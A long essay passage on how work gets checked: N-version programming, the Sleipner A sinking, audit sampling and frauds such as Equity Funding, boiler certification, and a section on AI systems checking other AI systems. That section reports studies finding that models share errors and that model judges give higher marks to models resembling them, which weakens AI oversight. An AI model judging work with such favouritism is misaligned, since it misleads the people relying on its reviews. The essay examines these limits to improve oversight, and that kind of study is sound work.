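Babbage wanted a machine to do such work, and Paul Curzon of Queen Mary University of London traces this interest partly to Babbage's own calculations for the *Nautical Almanac*. A machine would not get tired, and if it printed its results, no clerk or typesetter could miscopy them. Babbage's Difference Engine only had to add. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, for example, differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences grow by 2 each time. Given the starting numbers 1, 3 and 2, a machine can produce the whole table by adding.

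Running such a machine twice would expose a wheel that slipped once, but if the operator set a starting number wrongly, both runs would produce the same wrong table. Someone can also check a table of squares without squaring the numbers again, by subtracting neighbouring entries and then subtracting neighbouring results. The second set of differences should all be 2. If the table reads 1, 4, 9, 17, 25, the first differences are 3, 5, 8, 8 and the second are 2, 3, 0, which reveals the error.

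### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

*Correlated errors* are errors that two checkers tend to make on the same cases, so that agreement between them proves less than it seems to. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the mistakes in a document. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss mistakes independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share that both miss is

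p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of mistakes and their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent of mistakes. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 per cent, so the second checker has a 55 per cent chance of missing a mistake that the first has missed.

The problem remains even when the checkers are more careful. When p is small, p² is tiny and the formula comes to roughly ρp, so adding the second checker cuts the misses to about a fraction ρ of what they were. If two checkers each miss 1 per cent, with a correlation of 0.1, they will both miss about 0.11 per cent, which is eleven times the figure for independent checkers.

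Two checkers' errors can be correlated even if neither copies the other, because some mistakes are harder for both to spot. Suppose 90 per cent of mistakes are easy and each checker misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are hard and each checker misses 55 per cent of them. Each checker then misses 10 per cent of all mistakes. Even if their results on any given mistake are independent, they will both miss the same 3.25 per cent of mistakes, which gives a correlation of 0.25 between their errors.

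The overlap can also make the result look better than it is. Editors and biologists sometimes estimate a total from two incomplete searches by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number that both found. If there are 100 mistakes and two independent checkers find 90 each, about 81 should be found by both, and 90 × 90 ÷ 81 gives the correct total of 100. If the checkers' results have a correlation of 0.5, both find the same 85.5 mistakes on average, and the estimate falls to 94.7. They have found 94.5 between them, so they will conclude that almost nothing is left, although 5.5 mistakes remain.

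### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*N-version programming*, which Algirdas Avizienis and his colleague Chen proposed in the late 1970s, applies duplication to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two of three versions fail together on about three inputs in a million.

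Engineers were relying on this idea by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs' outputs didn't match. Such a system is safe when one program fails, but not when both produce the same wrong output.

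Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar points, evaluate 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

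Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and the data would have supported rejecting it at a far stricter level.

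Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, testing whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one point could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. The shared faults turned up in programs from both universities, some 3,000 miles apart, so the students hadn't copied them from a neighbour. Experience didn't help much either, as the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

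### The dispute over N-version programming

Avizienis and his former students objected that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" in a classroom, and that N-version programming meant something stricter. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams. He conjectured that applying it rigorously would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. His group also pointed to its own experiment, in which only one identical pair appeared among 82 faults removed from six programs.

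In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson made two points that seem to me decisive on independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not settle whether failures are independent. Avizienis's group also had not published the failure counts that would settle it. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics collected such data from 20 programs and also rejected independence.

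How much this matters depends on what the extra versions are for. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. Voting therefore removed about 94 per cent of failures. But if failures were independent, the published failure rates of the 27 programs imply that a majority of three would fail on only about one input in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have understated the risk by a factor of about 40.

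American regulators require that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Nobody can confirm that figure by running the software, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers could reach it on paper by multiplying the modest failure rates of several versions of the software, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

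Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming on one small problem, with programs of about 1,000 lines at most. They recommended caution in using it in systems on which lives depend, but did not conclude that it was useless. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post about the controversy, argues that the technique does improve reliability, but by too little to justify its cost compared with other ways of tolerating faults.

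### Sleipner A

Writing a second program from the same specification is a more independent check than rerunning the same computer model, which only gives the same answer again. In August 1991, an oil platform sank because of a wrong answer that rerunning the model would have repeated.

The base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian platform, consisted of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. The small triangular spaces where three cells met, called tricells, filled with seawater as the base was lowered, and the water pressed on their walls. During a controlled lowering to prepare for mounting the deck, a tricell wall failed and the whole structure sank to the bottom, 220 metres down. It was reduced to debris, a loss of about $700 million.

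The designers had used *finite element analysis*, in which a program divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces on each. According to a report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, the approximation was inaccurate at the tricells and understated the shear stresses (those that tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next) by 47 per cent. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reports that an inquiry by the oil company Statoil found two further errors. The steel reinforcement was badly detailed, and nobody had designed the tricell joint separately, so it had only the shear reinforcement meant for ordinary walls.

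An engineer can estimate the shear in such a wall by hand. Under 60 metres of seawater, the pressure is about 600 kilonewtons per square metre, so a strip of wall one metre high and, in round numbers, four metres wide carries 2,400 kilonewtons. By symmetry, half of this goes to each end, giving a shear of 1,200 kilonewtons. A figure 47 per cent too low would be about 640, an error that even a rough estimate would reveal. Bending is harder to estimate. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise for engineers based on the tricell wall, notes that it depends on the stiffness of the neighbouring walls and so calls for a computer analysis. It also recommends estimating forces by hand wherever possible.

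The pencil estimate is much less accurate than the computer analysis, but it is the better check. A second run of the program would have repeated the error in the first. An estimate that may be 15 per cent out will miss small errors, but it does not depend on how somebody divided the wall into blocks. Sleipner was not strictly a case of verification lag, because a suitable check already existed. If anyone did that check, it did not stop the construction.

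This suggests that an independent design check should start from the drawings and the depth of water, so that it can find errors in the first engineer's computer model. A second engineer who starts from that model can find mistakes in reading the results but will inherit the model's errors. It also helps to choose a second method that works well where the first is weak. *Design analysis and code checking of a large reinforced concrete structure*, which draws on experience with Shell's Draugen platform, describes separate local calculations of strength in areas where engineers know the usual computer analysis to be inaccurate. The check also has to cover each stage of the work, because a correct shear force would not by itself have revealed the badly detailed steel.

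*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) lists among its lessons better coordination between the preliminary design and the computer analysis, and a renewed emphasis on teaching basic structural mechanics.

### AI that checks AI

Companies now use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. The software company that doubled its output came to check most of its code changes this way. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the cost of checking to fall slowly. How far AI checkers can lower it depends partly on whether the models make different mistakes.

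Language models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would have picked the same answer a third of the time if they were guessing at random. On average, they did so 60 per cent of the time. On the second, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Comparing two models' answers reveals a mistake only when the answers differ, so it misses any wrong answer they share.

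Kim and colleagues found that choosing a checker from another company reduces shared errors only a little. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the second. The models' accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

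Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82 per cent by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For yes-or-no questions and equally accurate models, κ equals the correlation ρ in the formula for two checkers. The full measure also handles questions with several answers and accounts for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, κ rose with capability, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

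Goel and colleagues also examined models acting as judges, which marked written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model scored 41 per cent and Llama scored 51 per cent. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

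Both studies used models that are well behind the best of late 2026, and multiple-choice questions are unlike most real work. A higher correlation between models' errors also does not necessarily mean more undetected errors. In an invented example, two models each miss 10 per cent of mistakes, with a correlation of 0.3, so 3.7 per cent of mistakes are missed by both. If better models miss only 2 per cent each but the correlation rises to 0.6, both miss about 1.2 per cent. However, the second model now catches only about two fifths of the mistakes the first one misses, down from almost two thirds.

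Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding tools in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They generated programs from the original specification using 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the tool or the language did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Among pairs of failing programs from different tools, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

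Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority of three failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful, but much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than all the others put together. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, and the gain from 173 to 131 is modest. But AI has largely removed the old objection about cost, since writing another version now takes little human work. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Martyn Thomas (2026) suggested that several language models may share weaknesses, just as people taught in the same way do, and hoped for more research before anyone relied on them for safety.

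Most of the shared failures had one cause. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Testing a single flat triangle like this one could have exposed the fault in every affected program, whereas a fourth or fifth version might well have contained it too.

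The best second check on an AI system is therefore often something other than another AI system. If a model writes a legal brief that cites an invented case, a second model working from memory may accept the case because it sounds right, but a search of the court's records will not find it. A reviewer can run code, redo a sum on a calculator, compare a summary with the original document, or put a formal proof through several independent proof checkers. Where no mechanical check is available, a person can serve as the second reader. Using a different model as the second check is still better than using the same model twice.

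Anyone who plans to rely on two checkers can measure how often they miss the same mistakes by planting 200 in a set of documents and giving the same set to both. If each misses 20, and 11 of those are the same, the second checker has caught only 9 of the 20 that the first missed.

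## Checking a sample and the controls behind it

Checking work by doing it again roughly doubles its cost, which is too much for a company that makes millions of routine payments a year. A cheaper method is *sampling*, in which someone checks part of the work and draws a conclusion about the whole. If the checker picks items at random, a few hundred can show that errors are uncommon among millions, but not that there are none or that any particular unchecked item is right.

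Company auditors have long relied on checking a sample. An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells its shareholders whether they give a fair picture of its finances. In a small business, one person can compare every entry in the ledger with a receipt or an invoice. As companies grew, this became too slow, and auditors turned to *test checks*, in which they compared some of the entries and took the rest on trust. At first they chose the entries by judgement, not at random. They have not gone back to checking every entry. The *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), published by the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, says that examining every transaction would usually multiply the work "to an impracticable degree".

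### Goods that nobody counted

Once auditors stopped checking everything, someone had to decide how much they could leave unchecked. As late as 1892, British accountants disagreed about their duties, partly because so few cases had reached the courts. *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* (Chandler, 1996) describes how two Court of Appeal decisions soon appeared to settle the question. The second, in 1896, concerned the Kingston Cotton Mill.

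The mill's manager had overstated the quantity and value of its cotton and yarn at the end of every year from 1890 to 1893, which turned losses into apparent profits. *The Duties of Auditors*, a July 1896 article in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald, quotes the judgments at length. The auditors had copied the value of the stock from a journal whose summary the manager had signed, and marked it "as per manager's certificate" in the balance sheet. They checked that the summary agreed with the accounts beneath it but didn't test those accounts. The trial judge ordered them to repay the dividends the company had wrongly paid.

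The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. It held that "it is no part of an auditor's duty to take stock" and that auditors with no grounds for suspicion could rely on a manager whom everyone considered honest and competent. The judge's description of the auditor as "a watchdog but not a bloodhound" became the best-known line in auditing. Chandler (1998), in *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor*, found that he had adapted a phrase already in common use.

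The auditors could have caught the manager without leaving the office, by comparing the stock journal with other books that showed how much cotton the mill had bought and how much yarn it had sold. Between 20 and 25 per cent of the cotton went to waste in spinning. Suppose a mill starts the year with 100,000 pounds of cotton, buys 500,000 and sells 400,000 pounds of yarn. At 20 per cent waste, the yarn used up 500,000 pounds of cotton, so about 100,000 should remain. If the stock journal shows 250,000, something is wrong. The court accepted that such a comparison would have exposed the fraud, but held that reasonable care did not require it. One London newspaper complained that the ruling made auditors mere counting machines.

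The 1938 case of the American drug company McKesson & Robbins showed how much could go wrong when auditors did not look at the goods. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had compared prices with purchase invoices and collected certificates from company officials, but $18 million of the inventories did not exist, as Time magazine reported. Time's *DRUGS*, an article on the company's later recovery, describes it as an $87 million firm. The case alarmed other companies, and the directors of Schenley Distillers hired consulting engineers to go and confirm that their $44 million of stock was there.

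The accountants' own response was *Extensions of Auditing Procedure*, which their institute approved in September 1939. Auditors were now to check inventories by attending the stocktaking, and receivables by writing to customers to confirm what they owed. The comparison that would have exposed the Kingston manager might have found nothing at McKesson, because checking one set of papers against another only shows whether they agree. Someone had to visit the warehouse to see whether the stock existed.

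### Relying on a company's controls

Auditors also came to rely on *internal controls*, the routines a company uses to prevent or catch mistakes and theft. Under one common control, the clerk who approves an invoice may not also pay it. The American profession's auditing standards, adopted in 1948 and 1949, require the auditor to study these controls before deciding how much to test. If the controls are weak, the auditor should test more.

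The reasoning is sensible, because a good control operates on every payment, including those the auditor doesn't sample. But the auditor still needs evidence that people follow the control, and usually gets it from another sample. If an auditor draws 60 payments at random and finds a second signature on each, that is good evidence that at least 95 per cent of all the payments have one. It doesn't show that the second person read anything before signing, just as a programmer's approval without comment doesn't show that they studied a colleague's code.

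### What a clean sample proves

Test checks depended on the auditor's judgement, and nobody could calculate how much they proved. Random samples made that possible. Suppose that a share p of all items is wrong. One random item is right with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n random items are all right is

(1 − p)^n

For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor finds the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. If the true error rate were any higher, more than 95 samples in 100 would contain at least one error. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

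p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no errors in 299 randomly chosen items can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Each tenfold reduction in that limit takes about ten times as much checking, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 error-free items. If the sample contains one error, it must include 473 items in total to rule out a rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence.

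The total number of entries hardly matters. A sample of 299 items with no errors gives about as much evidence about ten million entries as about fifty thousand, which makes sampling very efficient for large volumes of routine work. The 95 per cent confidence level describes how the method performs over many samples. If exactly 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, about one sample in 20 of this size will still contain no errors.

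Sampling works badly when errors are rare and disastrous. Suppose a company makes ten million payments in a year, and one is a theft of £50 million. A random sample of 2,995 payments has a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. Auditors can improve the odds by giving every pound, rather than every payment, an equal chance of selection. If the payments total £1 billion, the theft is a twentieth of the money, and a random sample of 299 pounds is almost certain to include at least one that was stolen. This helps only where an item's size indicates how much harm it could do, and the length of a line in a computer program doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. A sample from the ledger also cannot include a debt that the company never recorded. The AICPA's committee thought that an auditor would have to write to almost every possible creditor to be sure of finding such a debt.

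The formula also assumes that the checker will recognise every error in the sample. Suppose someone has disguised the false entries so well that the checker spots only one in ten. A clean sample of 299 then rules out only error rates above about 10 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. If the checker can't spot any of them, a clean sample of any size rules out nothing.

### The Equity Funding fraud

The Equity Funding Corporation of America sold mutual fund shares together with life insurance. In a typical sale, a customer bought $1,000 of shares, borrowed $400 from the company against them, and used the loan to pay the first insurance premium. Staff began inventing loans as early as 1964 and insurance policies in 1969, and hid both from the auditors until 1973.

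Once the company had begun to invent policies, it could hardly stop. It passed most of them on to other insurers, a practice known as reinsurance. In the first year the reinsurer paid it about 80 per cent of the premium in cash. In later years the company had to hand over about 90 per cent of each premium (Flory and Cooper, 1976, *Equity Funding*), and because an invented customer paid nothing, it had to find the money itself. If it invented 100 policies, each with a premium of $100 a year, and kept them all in force, they would bring in $8,000 in the first year but cost $9,000 in the second. It would need about 113 more invented policies to cover that cost. In the third year it would owe about $19,000 and need about 240 more. By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books was fictitious.

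The auditors did not need a larger sample to find this. If they had drawn three policies at random, weighted by size, the chance that all three were genuine would have been about 4 per cent. The fraud went undetected because staff tampered with the evidence. When auditors asked for the file on an invented policy, employees forged an application and a medical report. Letters asking borrowers to confirm invented loans went to employees and their friends. To confirm $24 million of invented bonds, the conspirators rented an office in Chicago under a name close to that of a real bank. The auditors forgot to post their confirmation letter, and the conspirators spent several days fearing that it had gone to the real bank.

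They also used the company's computer to deceive the auditors. Flory and Cooper report that secret code numbers marked the false policies so that special programs could leave them out of selected printouts. For the 1972 audit, staff printed a list of loans that repeated the genuine ones until the list added up to the false total in the ledger. It left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Since only 1,000 three-digit numbers exist, repeats would look normal in a long list.

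People often cite the Equity Funding case as a failure of auditing "around" the computer. EDP Analyzer (1977), a newsletter on data processing, used this phrase for checking some of a computer's outputs without trying to verify the controls in its programs. To audit *through* the computer, an auditor has to examine the files and programs. At Equity Funding, this could have meant running the auditors' own program on the loan file, printing every name and full loan number, and comparing the total with the ledger. An auditor who used the company's program would first have had to test it, for example by entering invented transactions with known results. This work required people who understood computers, but most auditors had trained on paper records.

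The AICPA's committee rejected this explanation. It called the case a "computer-assisted fraud" and concluded that auditors could have detected it by hand. The main false entries were ordinary bookkeeping entries made manually, often without supporting documents. Commissions that should have arrived in cash were recorded instead as increases in customers' debts. The computer helped conceal the fraud, because inventing so much supporting detail by hand would have taken an enormous amount of clerical work.

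The accountants' professional body had an interest in finding that its standards needed little change, and the committee did not investigate what the auditors had done. I still find its argument persuasive for the loans, since an auditor with a full list of borrowers' names would have seen the same people repeatedly. It is less reassuring about the assets held through companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled, where the committee conceded that the usual procedures might have failed. In May 1975 a jury found three of the accountants involved guilty.

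So the case was only partly a verification lag. As with the Sleipner platform, a suitable check existed, but either nobody used it or nobody used it properly. But the computer had made false evidence much easier to produce, and auditors were slow to respond. In November 1973, eight months after the fraud became public, Flory and Cooper asked accounting firms whether the fraud had changed how they audited computerised accounts. Of the 105 that gave usable answers, 3 per cent had made formal changes and 7 per cent had not heard of the case. A former employee, rather than sampling, exposed the fraud by telephoning the New York insurance department and a financial analyst.

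### Documents that a lawsuit discards

Lawyers use samples to check work that software has already done. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses these examples to rank the rest by likely relevance. The lawyers read the documents near the top and discard those near the bottom unread. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, accepted this method for a collection of about three million emails. Lawyers generally regard it as the first ruling to do so.

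The main measure of success is *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Nobody knows how many relevant documents exist, so lawyers estimate the number by reading a random sample of the documents the software discarded.

Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. The software selects 20,000, and lawyers find that 9,000 are relevant. They then read 2,000 of the 80,000 discarded documents and find 25 relevant ones, or 1.25 per cent. This suggests that the software missed about 1,000 relevant documents, so recall is 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 90 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 86 and 93 per cent.

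The 1.25 per cent figure can mislead on its own. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents among those the software selected, the same figure would mean that the search had missed half of all the relevant documents. Even if a sample of 299 discarded documents includes no relevant ones, up to 1 per cent of the 80,000, or 800 documents, could still be relevant. A search that found 200 relevant documents might then have a recall of only 20 per cent.

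Courts can accept imperfect recall because lawyers reading by hand also miss documents. But a search with 90 per cent recall can still miss the most important email in the case, because recall counts every document equally. The sample used to measure recall will almost certainly not include that email either. Unlike most audits, a lawsuit has the safeguard of an opponent with a strong interest in finding what the search missed.

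### Software that tests every transaction

Auditors no longer have to limit themselves to samples. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest audit firms approve their software. It describes machine-learning tools that search all of a company's journal entries or sales for unusual patterns. When the firms supplied their evidence in 2024, they used generative AI only for general assistance, such as chatbots, and not to gather audit evidence. According to XBRL International's *Auditing with AI* (2025), the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) sets out what auditors should record on the audit file when they use AI tools, and uses a search for suspicious journal entries as its worked example.

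In March 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative AI and on agents that carry out several steps by themselves. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), also from the FRC, describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers the risks that a tool's output is wrong, that an auditor misuses a correct output, and that the firm's method falls short of auditing standards even when the tool works. On the last risk, the FRC warns that a tool may cover every transaction but provide less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional testing would. For example, tracing a sale to a signed order and a delivery note gives an auditor much stronger evidence about that sale than a program that scores ten million sales for oddness.

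The FRC accepts that an auditor may tolerate a higher risk of wrong outputs from the tools if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss something important. It also suggests having one language model review another's work, since different models may have different biases. That is reasonable, but Kim and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answers, which limits how much such a review can prove.

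American rules have changed too. In June 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, adopted amendments on what it calls technology-assisted analysis, for reasons given in PCAOB (2024). The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024) approved them in August. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company whose year matches the calendar, the 2026 audit is the first under the new rules.

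In *Chair Williams statement on adoption of amendments to clarify auditor responsibilities*, the board's chair at the time warned that auditors might not properly investigate the items their software picks out. She was also concerned that some might avoid such software, even where it would produce better evidence, because they doubted whether the old rules allowed it. Another amendment requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that comes from an outside party but reaches them through the company, such as a bank statement sent on as a file. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) notes that the board has published examples of how to do so. The conspirators at Equity Funding exploited the same weakness with paper documents, using a false bank in Chicago.

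### Deciding which exceptions matter

Testing every transaction removes the risk that a bad entry escapes because it wasn't in the sample, but a person can still investigate only a limited number of entries. Suppose a company has ten million journal entries, 100 of them fraudulent. Software flags 1 per cent of all entries, or 100,000, as unusual, including 90 of the 100 frauds. The audit team has time to investigate 200 entries.

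If the team picked 200 entries at random from the whole ledger, it would find 0.002 frauds on average. Picking 200 at random from the flagged entries raises this 90-fold to 0.18, but the team will still probably find nothing. To do better, it has to narrow down the flagged entries by ranking them or setting a stricter threshold. If the top 200 include 20 of the frauds, the software has greatly improved the audit. But if the frauds resemble ordinary entries made by a busy clerk, they will rank near the bottom with thousands of harmless mistakes, and a fraudster who knows how the software ranks entries will try to make that happen.

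The choice of threshold also affects who notices a mistake. An error that an auditor finds in a hand-drawn sample goes on file, and somebody has to explain it. But when a team raises a threshold because there are too many alerts, it no longer sees the entries below it, though the software may have flagged some of them correctly. If the team recorded how many alerts it closed and why, a second auditor could sample the closed ones, much as lawyers sample the documents they discard.

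Full coverage is also limited to what someone thought to look for. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor runs every contract in a set through an AI tool to find and summarise any leases. The tool does this correctly, but the auditor treats its output as a summary of the whole contracts and overlooks other obligations in them.

The two older cases show what such software can and cannot do. At the Kingston mill, a program could have taken a fraction of a second to compare cotton bought, yarn sold and stock remaining, and the false stock figures would have stood out. At McKesson & Robbins, a program could have compared every invoice with every inventory sheet and still not shown whether the warehouse was empty. Testing all the records is a great improvement when they contradict one another, but if someone has forged them to agree, the auditor still needs evidence from outside the company,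 which takes about as long to gather as it ever did.

### Michael Power's criticism

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as audits extended from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, auditors increasingly examined the system by which an organisation controlled its work instead of the work itself. Organisations responded by producing records that were easy to audit. An auditor can confirm that a hospital has a complaints procedure, and that staff log every complaint within five days, without learning whether patients received good care. Power worried that such audits reassure the public without giving it much information. The same worry applies when outside auditors look mainly at an AI developer's procedures.

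A defender of auditing can reply that no one has time to inspect every operation or payment, and that a sound control protects the many that nobody will inspect. An auditor who examined only samples of finished work would learn of a failure after it had happened, whereas one who noticed a missing control could warn of it beforehand. Since McKesson & Robbins, auditors have been expected both to test controls and to count some of the stock. Power's criticism is strongest where direct checks like the stock count have been dropped, or where nobody has agreed what good work is, so that auditors can check only the procedure.

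The FRC's study of the six firms gives some support to both sides. All six checked the work itself by testing whether a tool worked as intended before auditors used it, for instance by comparing its output with the expected answer. But none formally measured whether the tools had improved audits. In their monitoring, they mostly counted how many teams used the software, typically for licensing. The FRC understood that firms wanted to develop better measures and encouraged them to do so.

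## Approving the machine and its maker in advance

Auditors usually examine a company's accounts after the year has ended. Waiting until a steam boiler or an airliner is in use to check it would be too late, because its first serious failure may kill many people. Governments therefore often require *certification*, the approval of a product, or of the process used to make it, before anyone uses the product.

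An inspector can approve a product by testing it, for example by filling a boiler with water at well above its working pressure. The inspector can also approve a process by looking at how the maker works, including where the iron came from and who checked the rivets. Testing the product can reveal a mistake that nobody foresaw, but only if it shows up during the test. Inspecting the process can reveal a bad habit that would spoil many boilers, though a maker with good habits can still produce a bad one.

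### Boilers on American steamboats

Between 1816 and 1852, boiler explosions on American steamboats killed thousands of people, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper on the laws that followed. In 1824 members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats, but the proposal died. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, explains that the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about boilers.

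In the same year a group of mechanics and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute, which later supplied the missing knowledge. During the 1830s, with federal money, its researchers heated small boilers until they burst and measured how iron weakens at high temperatures. The experiments did not support the theory, held by many engineers, that red-hot iron split water into gases that then exploded. They also showed that gauge cocks, the small taps that engineers opened to find the water level, often gave false readings.

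Congress's first steamboat safety law, passed in 1838, required regular inspections of hulls and boilers but did not specify how to test a boiler or what an inspector had to know. The owner paid the inspector's fee. In the eight months before Congress acted again in 1852, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Under the new law, federal inspectors had to test high-pressure boilers with water at one and a half times their working pressure, and they licensed engineers and pilots. A passenger steamer could not legally sail without a certificate.

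Ignorance explains only part of the delay. *Gently Down the Stream* also describes opposition from steamboat owners and doubts about whether Congress had the constitutional power to interfere with private property.

Economic historians have questioned how much the laws achieved. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and steamboat traffic, found that the 1852 law reduced explosions dramatically at first and that the 1838 law did not. However, boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. Deaths could still rise as traffic grew, since halving the risk per mile while quadrupling the distance people travel doubles the number of deaths. The study suggests that the federal government may have improved safety more by funding research and spreading the results than by regulating. The effects of research and regulation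 are hard to separate, because the inspectors of the 1850s could draw on the research of the 1830s.

An inspection service can also back the wrong remedy. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) describes how the Treasury Department introduced the Evans safety guard, a patented device, after the 1852 law. Working engineers resisted it, and Bernhardt treats it as a failure.

### Insurers and the boiler code

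The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, in Connecticut, sold factory owners insurance with regular inspections. Hartford had to pay if a boiler exploded, so its inspectors had good reason to look for cracks. But an owner could run a boiler without insurance, and the company could only refuse to cover a dangerous one.

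Inspectors also needed a common rule for how strong a boiler had to be. Some states wrote their own, so a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) offered a model code, known as the 1914 edition, which it issued in 1915. The code gives the highest pressure allowed in a cylindrical boiler shell as

P = (S × t × E) ÷ (R × F)

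Here S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the solid plate's, and R the inside radius. F is a safety factor, set at 5 for new boilers. For a half-inch plate of steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with joints 80 per cent as strong as the plate and an inside radius of 30 inches, the limit is 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. Any two inspectors will get the same answer, whether they work for the state, the maker or an insurer. ASME could not force anyone to use the formula, but states and cities could, by writing the code into law.

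### Testing software for three billion hours

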